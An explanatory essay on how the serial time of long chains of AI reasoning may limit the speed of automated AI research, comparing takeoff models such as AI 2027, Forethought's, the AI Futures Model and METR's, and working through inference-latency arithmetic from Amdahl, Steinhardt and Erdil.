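# How the serial time of long AI reasoning limits the speed of automated research

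## Why longer thinking could slow research

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in 2024, and developers have since found that such models solve harder problems when they write more. But writing takes time, and each step builds on the ones before it, so adding computers does little to finish a long piece of reasoning sooner. This matters most to people who expect AI to take over scientific research, and research on AI in particular. In many of their forecasts, automated researchers work tens of times faster than human ones. If these systems do their best work only after days or weeks of unbroken reasoning, the time this takes may limit their speed in a way that more hardware can't easily fix.

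Such forecasts often rest on a takeoff model, a quantitative model of how fast AI improves once AI does much of the research on AI. The modeller makes assumptions about how many automated researchers there will be, how fast each one works and how much their joint effort speeds up progress. From these, the model calculates AI capability over time.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. One run of the model's computation, a forward pass, takes in all the text so far and ordinarily yields one new token. The software then adds that token to the text and starts another forward pass on the slightly longer text. The hundredth token of an answer has to wait for the ninety-ninth, because the ninety-ninth is part of the input from which the model computes the hundredth. (Reading is different. The tokens of a question all exist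 at the start, so the computer can process them together.)

The reasoning that a model writes out before or between its answers and actions is its chain of thought. People in the field call this process "thinking", and they call the computation a model uses while working on a problem, rather than during training, "test-time compute". Liu writes in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on a Stanford lecture about reasoning models, that serial computation adds depth because one line of thought can use its own intermediate results. For example, a model that proves a lemma can rely on it only in later parts of the chain.

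The time a chain of reasoning takes is its length in tokens divided by its serial speed, the number of tokens generated per second within that one chain. At a round figure of 50 tokens a second, a chain of 10,000 tokens takes a little over three minutes, one of a million tokens takes about five and a half hours, and one of 100 million tokens takes about 23 days.

### Latency and throughput

Latency is the clock time a computation takes. Throughput is the number of tokens a system produces per second across all the chains it runs. The two are easy to confuse because both are called "speed".

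Suppose a data centre runs a thousand reasoning chains at once, each 180,000 tokens long and generated at 50 tokens a second. After one hour it has a thousand answers. A single chain would also take an hour, so running a thousand in parallel raises throughput from 50 tokens a second to 50,000 but doesn't produce the first answer any sooner.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that a system of AI agents (models that can use tools, run code and send each other messages) had resolved a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at the same time. It reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started and used about 130 billion output tokens. That is roughly 410,000 tokens a second for the whole group but only about 41 per agent. The per-agent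 figure is a rough average, because the number of agents is approximate and agents presumably spent some of the time waiting for code to run. A single agent writing at that pace would have needed about a century to produce the same amount of text.

Nobody knows how much of the text the proof needed, and many agents must have followed dead ends or repeated one another. The finishing time depends on the critical path, the longest sequence of steps in which each must wait for the one before. At least one step on this path is known, since another model took a further 17 hours to turn the finished proof into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI also had nearly 100 agents work for about 50 hours on a related question, about the Euler equations, and they settled it too. The two problems differ too much to show how much the extra agents helped, but both efforts took days despite a hundredfold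 difference in the number of agents.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers met this problem long before language models. The standard statement of it, Amdahl's law, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of the job gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the fraction of the original time spent on the part that can be accelerated, and s is that part's speedup factor.

If a journey takes eight hours, with six in the air and two getting to and from airports, then f = 0.75. An aircraft twice as fast cuts the flight to three hours and the journey to five, a speed-up of 1.6. Even if the flight took no time, the passenger would still spend two hours on the ground, so the speed-up would be four. Similarly, Hill and Marty (2017) write in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* that if a program spends 75 percent of its time in one function, making that function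 infinitely fast makes the whole program at most four times faster.

Amdahl (1967) argued against building large computers out of many small processors. About 40 percent of the instructions in real workloads were for managing data, and this housekeeping appeared to be sequential. Even if designers halved it, the housekeeping alone would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the sequential rate. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

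As Hill and Marty recount, gains in the speed of a single processor began to run out in the mid-2000s, so manufacturers turned to putting several processors on a chip. By 2017 a single processor was about 20 times slower than it would have been if the old rate of doubling had continued.

### Brown's argument

In a 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, the host asked Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped develop o1, what the likely cause would be if gains from test-time compute had hit a wall by 2030. Brown gave two possible causes, money and clock time. He said that as models go from thinking for three minutes to three hours, three days and three weeks, each step costs more. Longer thinking also slows research, because researchers can iterate easily on a model that responds at once but with much more difficulty on one that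 takes three hours. With a model that thinks for three weeks, Brown said, "It takes you at least three weeks to do those evaluations", and the researchers can't act on what they learn until then. He called this "actually the strongest case for long timelines", meaning forecasts that AI is far from milestones such as matching human experts.

Laboratories can partly make up for slow experiments by running many side by side. Brown granted that this works "to some extent", but said that researchers often need to see one result before they can decide what to try next. A laboratory that runs three-hour tests back to back can complete about 2,900 rounds a year, but with three-week tests it can complete only 17. If it tests a hundred variants in each round, it gets 1,700 results a year but still has only 17 chances to learn from one batch before designing the next.

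He also said that the strength of the argument depends on the field, and gave drug discovery as a case where the wait could be a real bottleneck, because finding out whether a drug extends human life requires observing how long people live. This delay doesn't come from generating tokens, but the same argument applies because the delay is also on the critical path and no amount of computing can remove it.

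Any slowdown in research depends heavily on whether better models will keep needing more time to think. In the same interview, Brown said that o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, thought longer than an early version of o1 on some questions, though not radically longer, and was much better because it had improved at thinking. He made a similar comparison a year later in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), saying that GPT-5.4 thinks much longer than its successor GPT-5.5 at maximum settings, but that GPT-5.5 is stronger for the same thinking time. A given task can therefore get quicker from one model to the next. The argument about waiting concerns the hardest tasks a model can do at all, and the thinking time for those has tended to increase.

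### From seconds to weeks

In *RL for LLMs*, the slides for a 2026 Stanford lecture, Brown writes that o1 ran for seconds, o3 for minutes, and the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Brown adds that scaffolds "today" run for days or weeks. A scaffold is software that feeds a model's outputs back to it, gives it tools and keeps it going after a single chain of thought would have stopped.

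The long run times were partly deliberate. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) describes how a team of three at OpenAI set out, a few months before the Olympiad, to train a model to think on its own for hours. The model worked in text alone, without tools. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's next aim was sessions lasting several days. Brown told No Priors that by June 2026, users had started tasks that took more than a week to finish, using a new command that sets a model working towards a goal.

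The last step in the series, a scaffold that runs for a week, may spend much of that time executing code and may run many chains of reasoning at once, whereas an Olympiad model that reasons for hours in plain text is writing tokens the whole time. Even in shorter tasks, some of the elapsed time can go to running code. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol design rules for managing inventory. The model reasoned for three to five minutes when it had no computing budget to test its ideas. With a budget of an hour's computing, queries took up to about 67 minutes, part of which was spent running programs.

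Published figures for thinking time can also include work done in parallel. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) released several hundred new mathematical results and reported that the average compute behind each was equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) translates that very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens. A single chain could write 1 million tokens in three hours at about 93 tokens a second, but 20 million would require about 1,850 a second. If the true figure is near the top of the range, several chains probably ran in parallel. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the prompt for another 2026 proof included instructions to delegate to as many as 64 parallel agents and to spend at least eight hours before giving up.

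Whether a week of thinking achieves more than a day depends on the task, Brown said in No Priors. A model that doesn't know when Abraham Lincoln was born will hardly do better after a week than after a few seconds, while a model solving a sudoku can keep trying combinations until one fits. Most tasks fall somewhere between, and he cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models were still improving after 100 million tokens. The institute's own *More compute, more capability* likewise finds that raising the cap on compute lets agents solve harder tasks. However, *Humans don't just sample* found that current agents stopped improving within 24 hours on a two-week coding contest from 2022, while the best human contestants kept improving to the end. On tasks like that one, there is little reason to wait for a three-week run, because most of the time would be wasted.

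By mid-2026 Brown was drawing a somewhat different conclusion from the same premise. He no longer spoke of long timelines, and told No Priors that things were moving very fast. But he doubted there would be an "overnight intelligence explosion", in which a model finds a way to make itself smarter and the smarter version at once finds another. If models reach their full ability only after running for a long time, each round of improvement has to wait for the run, and "time itself becomes a bottleneck". He also made Amdahl's point that when some things get a hundred times faster, the things that don't will hold you up. He expected those bottlenecks to shrink over time and the takeoff to be gradual. This claim is easier to defend than the one from 2025 because it is weaker, and it still allows for a takeoff that finishes within a couple of years.

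### The opposite intuition

The same facts could also suggest that machines will gain most on serial work. If a proof takes one mathematician a hundred days of thought, with every step resting on the step before, a hundred mathematicians couldn't finish it in a day, but a machine that thinks fifty times faster would finish it in two. People could always speed up easily divided work by hiring, but until now they couldn't speed up a single train of thought. Amdahl's advice also supports this view, since he recommended making the single processor faster.

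Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a description of future AI in which millions of copies take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the response time of the physical world or of software they use may limit them. In this description, thinking is fast and the delays come from everything else, whereas in Brown's account the thinking itself causes the delay.

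Which picture fits depends on the speed multiplier, the time a human researcher needs for a task divided by the time the AI needs. An AI that takes three weeks on a task that would take a person three years is about fifty times faster, though its developers still have to wait three weeks for a test result. The multiplier falls as chains get longer and rises as tokens come faster. Suppose a problem takes a mathematician 100 hours, and a model writes 50 tokens a second in a single chain. If the model needs a million tokens, the low end of the estimate by Leech and colleagues, it finishes in five and a half hours and is 18 times faster than the mathematician. If it needs 20 million, it takes 111 hours and is slower than the mathematician.

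## How fast takeoff models assume AI researchers work

People who build takeoff models rarely calculate a speed multiplier from the length of a reasoning chain and how fast its tokens are generated. The forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario starts from chips and memory. The research organisation Forethought picked a round number as part of a definition. The AI Futures Model and a simpler model from METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, have no separate number for the speed of a single AI researcher.

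### AI 2027: trading copies for speed

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company automates its own research and has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. A supplement to the scenario, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimates how many AI researchers such a company could run and how fast each would think.

The estimate turns on memory. To produce one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers that training has set) from its memory. It also has to read a cache, which holds intermediate results for every token already in the chain. A chip can work on many chains at once, and then one reading of the parameters serves all of them, but each chain needs a cache of its own. In outline:

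tokens per second in each chain = bandwidth / (size of parameters + number of chains × cache per chain)

Bandwidth is the amount of data the chips can read per second.

Dean's example is a model with 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes at four bits each. It runs on a chip that Dean expects the company to design by 2027. The chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second, about 200 times that of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. The parameters and 1.8 terabytes for miscellaneous uses leave 11 terabytes for caches. Dean calculates that this is enough for 440 chains with an average length of 20,000 tokens. A thousand chips, each holding the whole model, can therefore run 440,000 AI researchers. To add one token to every chain, a chip has to read all 16 terabytes of parameters and caches, so each researcher generates 45 tokens a second.

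To make the researchers faster, the company can run the model across groups of ten chips and give each group only ten chains. The ten chips read 7,200 terabytes a second and need about 5.3 terabytes to add a token to every chain, so each chain grows by 1,350 tokens a second. Each researcher thinks 30 times faster than before, but the same thousand chips now run only 1,000 researchers, and total throughput drops from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Dean assumes that the links between the ten chips cause no delay. Running one model across all thousand chips would lose too much time to communication.

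The scenario uses a point in between, with 300,000 copies in early 2027 thinking at 230 tokens a second, which Dean puts at around 20 times human thinking speed. These copies run on about 4,000 chips, and groups of four chips with 300 chains each would produce exactly these figures. The hardware would allow many other combinations, and the choice of this one rests on what Dean calls naive speculation that the company would care about speed and the number of copies roughly equally. Dean expects the preference to shift towards speed in 2028, as extra copies add less and less. The slow end of Dean's range is close to the rough average of 41 tokens a second for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents.

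During 2027, the chips available for this work increase from 4,000 to 10,000, and the model shrinks to 2 trillion parameters while becoming more capable. The number of copies and their speed both rise, reaching 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second in the last quarter. Dean's summary gives higher figures of about a million copies at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. At the usual three-quarters of a word per token, 430 tokens a second is only about 320 words a second.

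The AIs' speed accounts for surprisingly little of the acceleration in AI research in this scenario. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, their speed less than doubles and the number of copies doubles, while the multiplier on the pace of AI research rises from 4 to 2,000. Most of that increase has to come from AIs getting better at research.

### What the AI 2027 speeds take for granted

If 500 words a second is 50 times human speed, a person thinks at about 10 words a second. Even if that figure is fair, comparing rates doesn't account for how many words a task takes. An AI that produces words at 20 times human speed but needs ten times as many of them finishes a task only twice as fast as a person.

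The other premise is that chains average 20,000 tokens. At 230 tokens a second, a copy writes that much in 87 seconds. The low end of Leech and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI's mathematical results is a million tokens, which is 50 times as long. Each token adds 1.25 megabytes to a chain's cache on Dean's figures, so longer chains leave room for fewer copies. The table changes the average length and keeps Dean's other assumptions.

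| Average chain length (tokens) | Cache per chain | Copies at 45 tokens a second (1,000 chips) | Copies at 230 tokens a second (4,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 25 gigabytes | 440,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 125 gigabytes | 88,000 | 60,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25 terabytes | 8,800 | 6,000 |

In the 45-token column the chips run out of memory. In the 230-token column memory is left over, but reading any more cache would slow every chain down. Either way, an average of a million tokens cuts the scenario's workforce to a fiftieth, which would still be a large staff of six thousand tireless researchers.

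The table probably overstates the loss. The loss depends on how much text a copy holds at one moment, which can be much less than everything it has written. Software can have a model summarise its earlier work and discard the rest, so the model can think for a week without ever holding a million tokens. Engineers can also compress the cache. Dean's figures seem to include some compression already. Dean assumes a model with 250 layers and a width of 50,000, which would ordinarily store about 12.5 megabytes per token at four bits a number. At that rate only 44 chains would fit on a chip, so Dean's figure of 440 implies a cache ten times smaller.

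The number of copies and their speed are separate quantities in this forecast, and Dean shows how a company can trade one for the other. In the calculation, the length of reasoning affects only memory use. A chain fifty times longer takes up fifty times more cache, but its result is not modeled as arriving any later.

Dean does allow for the length of reasoning in a rough check on how much OpenAI's staff used models in 2024. Writing 800,000 tokens per employee per day at 100 tokens a second would take about 8,000 seconds in a single chain. Dean applies an "8:1" chain-of-thought ratio and gets about 1,000 seconds, or 16 minutes. That figure seems to cover only the text the employee sees and to leave out the two hours the model would spend writing its reasoning.

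### Forethought: thirty copies at thirty times human speed

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what happens after AI takes over all the research at an AI company while the company's stock of chips stays fixed. They call AI that can do all this research ASARA, for "AI systems for AI R&D automation". By their definition, ASARA can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed, which multiplies the company's cognitive labour by 900.

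Davidson and Houlden stipulate both figures of 30 rather than deriving them from chip or token speeds. They explain that they wanted a threshold between two unhelpful extremes. If ASARA meant only a tenfold increase in labour, the simulated explosion would start slowly and take years, long enough for growth in computing power, which the simulation leaves out, to matter a great deal. If it meant a 100,000-fold increase, much of the explosion would be over before the simulation began. They add that a real system qualifies if it speeds up research as much as 30 copies at 30 times human speed would, even if it works differently. An AI that takes as long as a person over every problem could therefore still count as ASARA, if the company could run enough copies or each copy was good enough.

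For the starting point of the simulation, Davidson and Houlden treat speed and numbers separately. One of their methods for estimating how much ASARA would accelerate software progress uses a simple formula:

speed-up = (copies^λ × speed)^α

The model uses a parallel-labour exponent λ of 0.6, because researchers working side by side get in each other's way and some work has to be done in sequence. It uses an exponent α of 0.5 because research also needs compute for experiments, so extra thought alone brings diminishing returns. Thirty times as many researchers then speed up progress by a factor of 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or 2.8, and researchers who think 30 times faster speed it up by 30^0.5, or 5.5. The combined speed-up is a factor of 15. Other methods, including surveys of AI researchers, gave values mostly between 5 and 28, and the final estimate is a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. This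 estimate leans towards caution partly because weaker AIs will already have made the easy gains by then.

Once the simulation is running, speed no longer has a separate place. Davidson and Houlden measure the level of software by the number of parallel copies the company could run on the same chips. When better software makes the AIs faster or cleverer, they convert the gain into however many extra copies would have helped as much. Each doubling of software then takes

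2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Here r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and p is λ times α, with a median of 0.3 and a range of 0.15 to 0.6. If r is 2.5 and p is 0.3, each doubling takes 12 percent less time than the last, and the pace of progress itself doubles after five or six doublings. If p is 0.15 that takes 11 doublings, and if p is 0.6 it takes fewer than three. So how badly parallel researchers get in each other's way affects how quickly an explosion builds up, but at a given r it doesn't decide whether one happens. That depends on whether r is above 1, and Davidson and Houlden put the chance of this at about 60 percent.

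They also sketch how six years' worth of AI progress after this point could lead from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed. The rise to 120 comes from an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Six years of progress at recent rates corresponds to a millionfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software. Greenblatt guessed that this might give a developer 1,000 times as many copies, each four times as fast and significantly more capable. By the formula above, the extra copies would make research about eight times faster and the extra speed would double that, leaving aside the gain in capability.

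The figure of 120 is only an illustration, and the simulation doesn't depend on it, but it shows that Greenblatt expected a modest increase in speed from an enormous improvement in AI. Neither the sketch nor the simulation accounts for the length of reasoning separately. "Thinking 30 times as fast" describes how soon the work gets done, so the 30 already includes the effect of any longer chains of reasoning, but a reader can't tell how large that effect is. If later systems need longer chains for harder research, the time spent generating them could use up part or all of the fourfold gain in speed.

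### The AI Futures Model: one quantity of labour

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the AI Futures Project's replacement for the model behind AI 2027. The old model's main milestone was the "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a company's programmers would be if all of them were as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies each. Forethought's definition also uses 30 for both speed and copies. The new milestone, the "automated coder", is an AI that can replace a company's whole programming staff. Its definition limits the compute the AI may use but doesn't set a speed.

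The model gets from AI to research progress in four steps:

1. For each kind of coding task, add human labour to AI labour. AI labour is the compute devoted to the task times the AI's efficiency at it, which is zero until the AI can do the task at all.
2. Combine the tasks into a total, L. One task can stand in for another only slightly, so those that get little labour hold back the rest.
3. Raise L to the power λ, about 0.5, to get "serial coding labour".
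4. Combine serial coding labour with the compute available for experiments to get the rate of experimentation. Multiply this by research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, to get total research effort.

In step 3, L includes all the work the AIs do, and the same exponent, λ, applies to all of it, whether the company runs many slow AIs or a few fast ones. The difference between the two ought to show up at this step. At λ = 0.5, a hundred times the labour counts as a tenfold increase in pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, gives an example from his own settings, in which the serial multiplier reaches about 10 in May 2030, when the parallel multiplier is about 100.

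The table below shows how much this matters by comparison with Davidson and Houlden's formula. Each workforce in the table does 900 times the work of one human researcher. The two columns of results measure different things, so results are comparable only within a column.

| What replaces each researcher | Speed-up of software progress, Davidson and Houlden | Serial coding labour, AI Futures Model |
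|---|---|---|
| 900 copies at human speed | 7.7 | 30 |
| 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 15 | 30 |
| 1 copy at 900 times human speed | 30 | 30 |

If long reasoning made AI researchers slow but computing was cheap enough for a company to run a great many of them, Davidson and Houlden's formula would account for the lost speed. The AI Futures Model wouldn't, so it would overestimate their progress. If AIs instead turn out to be few and very fast, the AI Futures Model will underestimate their progress, because it includes a penalty for crowding that doesn't occur.

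A power law also has no ceiling. At λ = 0.5, four times as much labour always doubles the pace, however large the workforce is. But adding even a million researchers doesn't shorten a critical path. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) describes the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine work as a missing parameter in models of technological development, and λ is at best a rough stand-in for it.

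In the AI Futures Model, compute rather than serial reasoning time limits how much AI labour can speed up research. In step 4, labour can only partly make up for a shortage of experiments, so even unlimited coding labour would speed up research by a finite factor. The modellers are very unsure how large that factor is, with a 90 percent interval from 2 to 201. In a note on what to improve next, Kokotajlo said he wanted to think more about "serial speed bottlenecks" because the model currently assumes experiment compute will be the limit. If that assumption is right, slower AI reasoning may delay research only slightly, since the AI would mostly have been waiting for results anyway.

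Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed their preferred method for predicting when the automated coder will arrive. It now starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In the simplest version, Kokotajlo estimates that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the automated coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

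In the full model, the milestone comes at an uplift (L) of 32 in the median case. This is the value before step 3, so it corresponds to a serial multiplier of only about 5.7. On these settings, the first AI that could replace all of a company's programmers would speed up coding as much as making each programmer about six times faster. That is much less than under the old definition, which had 30 copies working at 30 times human speed.

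The same update added a delay that every copy has to wait through. A company can't benefit from better software until it has trained a model with it, and Lifland and colleagues found that including the training time made takeoff somewhat slower. Brendan Halstead suspected that there were more delays of this kind. In his personal forecast in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he adjusted the model's results for "unknown serial bottlenecks" by giving each simulated takeoff a 25 percent chance of having to last at least six months. He reasoned that real AI research has many more interacting steps than the model. The adjustment is a guess, and he didn't derive the six months from how long a chain of reasoning takes. Neither the December model nor the August revision has a variable for the length of reasoning.

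### METR: automated work takes no time

Thomas Kwa found the AI Futures Model, with its 33 parameters, hard to understand and too sensitive to some of them. In February 2026 he published one with eight, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Its central equation is

rate of software progress = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is now human labour alone, f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, C is compute and S is the level of software. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better. As compute and software grow, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 1 but never reaches it.

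In Kwa's model, human researchers do only the tasks that AI can't. If AI can do a fraction f of tasks, the same number of people can put 1/(1 − f) times as much labour into each remaining task. Labour per task doubles when AI can do half the tasks and rises a hundredfold when it can do 99 percent. This is Amdahl's law with an infinite speed-up for the accelerated part. Kwa assumes that once AI can do a task, that task is never a bottleneck, because AIs will do it either much faster than humans in series or somewhat faster in parallel. The equation therefore leaves out the AIs' speed, their number and the length of their reasoning.

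Labour has a fairly weak effect in this model. Kwa's parameter ranges put α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so a hundredfold gain in labour makes research only 1.6 to 5 times faster, before counting any growth in compute. He also observes that automation adds parallel labour, which translates poorly into serial labour, so growth in compute raises research output more. The model still reaches 99 percent automation in 2032 in the median case, and in most simulations research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

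Amdahl's full formula gives a rough idea of how much the assumption of an infinite speed-up matters. Suppose that research tasks have to follow one another, and that AI does its share 20 times as fast as people would. With half the tasks automated, the whole job goes 1.9 times faster, close to the factor of 2 that an infinite speed-up would give. With 99 percent automated, it goes about 17 times faster instead of 100, because the AI's own work then takes up most of the remaining time. If long reasoning kept the AI to twice human speed, the job would go only about twice as fast even at 99 percent. The effect on the pace of research is considerably smaller, because that pace depends only weakly on labour. At α = 0.2, the drop from 100 to 17 lowers labour's contribution from a factor of 2.5 to 1.8. Kwa's assumption is therefore fairly safe for the AI of early 2026, when he put automation at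 between 25 and 50 percent, and weakest at the 99 percent milestone that the model is meant to predict.

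## What sets the time to produce one token

Dean's figures of 45 to 1,350 tokens a second include only the time chips spend reading their memory and leave out any delay from the links between chips. When a company wants to run a single chain as fast as possible, that delay can matter more than the memory reads. Beyond a certain number of chips, adding another one makes the chain slower.

### Inside a forward pass

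A language model is a stack of layers. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta that engineers often use as an example, has 80 layers and 70 billion parameters, also known as weights. Inside the model, a token is a list of 8,192 numbers. Each layer transforms the list, and the next layer starts from the result. Within a layer, the computer goes through these steps:

1. Multiply the list by a matrix of weights to get a query, a key and a value for the new token.
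2. Compare the query with the keys of all earlier tokens in the chain, and blend their values according to how well the keys match. This step is attention, and the stored keys and values are the cache that takes up so much memory in Dean's forecast.
3. Multiply the blend by a second matrix.
4. Multiply the result by a third matrix and then by a fourth.

After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. Each of the four multiplications in a layer needs the result of the one before, so every token takes 320 multiplications in a row. A forward pass is therefore also serial, on a scale of microseconds.

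The arithmetic for one token takes an H100 about 0.14 milliseconds. Each of the model's 70 billion weights takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 140 billion operations, and the chip can do about a million billion a second. Moving the weights to the circuits that do the arithmetic takes much longer. At two bytes each, the weights fill 140 gigabytes, but the fast memory on the chip itself holds only about 50 megabytes, so the chip has to fetch all the weights from its main memory again for every token. At 3.35 terabytes a second, this takes 42 milliseconds. The H100's 80 gigabytes of main memory are too small to hold this model, but if the model fit, a single chip would produce 24 tokens a second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) also puts the limit for a model of this size at a few tens of tokens a second, even on the chip with the fastest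 main memory.

The circuits would be doing arithmetic for less than one percent of that time. An operator can use the idle time by batching, which means running about 300 chains on each reading of the weights, so that the arithmetic takes about as long as the reading. In the ideal case, batching multiplies throughput by 300 without slowing any chain.

To speed up a single chain, which batching doesn't do, the operator has to divide every weight matrix among several chips, which read their shares at the same time. Each chip computes only part of the result of each multiplication, so the chips have to exchange and add their parts before the next multiplication can start. Engineers call this step an all-reduce, or reduction for short.

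Real chips also lose time to overheads that this arithmetic ignores. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed single chains on four Nvidia chips and found that the H100 fell well short of the speed its memory should allow, because starting each small program on the chip takes time. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) tested Nvidia's much newer B300 on a very small model, with 1.7 billion parameters. The B300 could read the model's weights in about 0.2 milliseconds, but producing a token took 2.15 milliseconds. They attribute more than a millisecond of this to running software and starting programs, which takes time for every token, however small the model. Both work for a start-up that is designing a rival chip, and they used standard software without tuning it. They estimate that careful tuning would about halve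 their chip's advantage.

### Steinhardt's rule

In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, thinking about future AI systems that do research, asked how fast a forward pass could be with unlimited chips.

Steinhardt treated the pass as a series of matrix multiplications and split each matrix into square blocks, one per chip. A wider model has more blocks and needs more chips, but it takes no longer. The speed depends on how small the blocks can get before the chips spend most of their time reading memory or waiting for the network. On the A100, the chip before the H100, one multiplication would take about a microsecond under ideal conditions and four or five under realistic ones. By Steinhardt's count, a typical large model of that period needed about 160 multiplications in a row, so a pass would take about 0.7 milliseconds, equivalent to 1,400 tokens a second.

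An operator could go faster still by leaving some of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused. Suppose the operator halves both the side of each block and the number of chains in the batch. Each chip then has an eighth as much arithmetic to do but a quarter as much memory to read. Reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so the pass takes a quarter as long as before, and the chips use half their arithmetic capacity. In general, cutting utilisation by a factor of k makes the pass k² times faster. Serving the same number of chains four times as fast takes eight times as many chips, so each token costs only twice as much.

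If the rule held indefinitely, running the chips at a tenth of their capacity would make the pass a hundred times faster, producing more than 100,000 tokens a second. Steinhardt expected the rule to fail once the delay in sending each message, one or two microseconds, took up most of the time, but left this out of the analysis. With 160 multiplications and a delay of 1.5 microseconds for each, the delays alone would take 0.24 milliseconds per token, limiting a chain to about 4,000 tokens a second. In 2024, the fastest provider using Nvidia chips ran Llama 3 70B at only about 150 tokens a second.

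### A fastest setting that money can't improve

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, asks why providers don't run models much faster if speed costs as little as Steinhardt's rule implies. The answer is that the delay grows as the operator adds chips, because each reduction then involves more of them.

Suppose the chips taking part in a reduction form a ring, and each can send a message to its neighbour in one hop. With R chips in the ring, it takes R − 1 hops to add up the partial results and another R − 1 to send the total to everyone. If the operator has N chips and divides each matrix along both its sides, a reduction involves only about √N of them. Erdil's simple formula for one token is

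latency = layers × reductions per layer × hop time × 2(√N − 1) + bytes of weights / (N × bandwidth)

As the number of chips, N, increases, the time for messages between them rises and the time to read the weights falls. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with four reductions each. On H100s, a hop takes about one microsecond, and the chips together read 140 gigabytes of weights, each at 3.35 terabytes a second.

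| Chips | Messages (milliseconds) | Reading weights (milliseconds) | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 41.8 | 24 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 156 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 221 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 236 |
| 64 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 195 |
| 256 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 102 |

The best number of chips is

N = (bytes of weights / (bandwidth × layers × reductions per layer × hop time))^(2/3)

Here that is (41.8 / 0.32)^(2/3), or about 26 chips, which gives 236 tokens a second. A company with 256 chips to spare would do better to leave 230 of them out. (The last row of the table is somewhat too pessimistic, since engineers would connect a group that large as a tree, in which delay grows more slowly than in a ring.)

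In this example, doubling the memory bandwidth raises the maximum speed by only 31%, from 236 to 310 tokens a second, while halving the hop time raises it to 364. Halving the number of reductions would have the same effect as halving the hop time, and this is sometimes possible. Google's PaLM models run attention and the last two multiplications in parallel, which can cut the reductions per layer from four to two.

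In the formula, extra depth also adds more time than extra width, because every layer adds another set of reductions. Larger models are usually both deeper and wider, and under reasonable assumptions about the proportions, the maximum speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. Measurements of dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token) fit this well. Google's best times per token for PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds. So if a new model has ten times as many parameters as the last and nothing else changes, its chains of reasoning run about a third as fast.

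### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula ignores the cache, so it applies only to short chains. It also assumes that the network has unlimited bandwidth and that a reduction has no start-up time. Erdil's full model removes these simplifications. It also covers language models that use only some of their parameters for each token, other ways of dividing the work, and more realistic rates for memory and arithmetic. Starting a program on the chip takes about 4 microseconds, and starting a reduction takes 6.8 microseconds before the first hop. Reductions that cross between servers take even longer.

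These additions roughly halve the maximum speed. For Llama 3 70B with weights stored at one byte each, the simple formula gives 310 tokens a second, while the model with these additions gives 152 on 24 chips.

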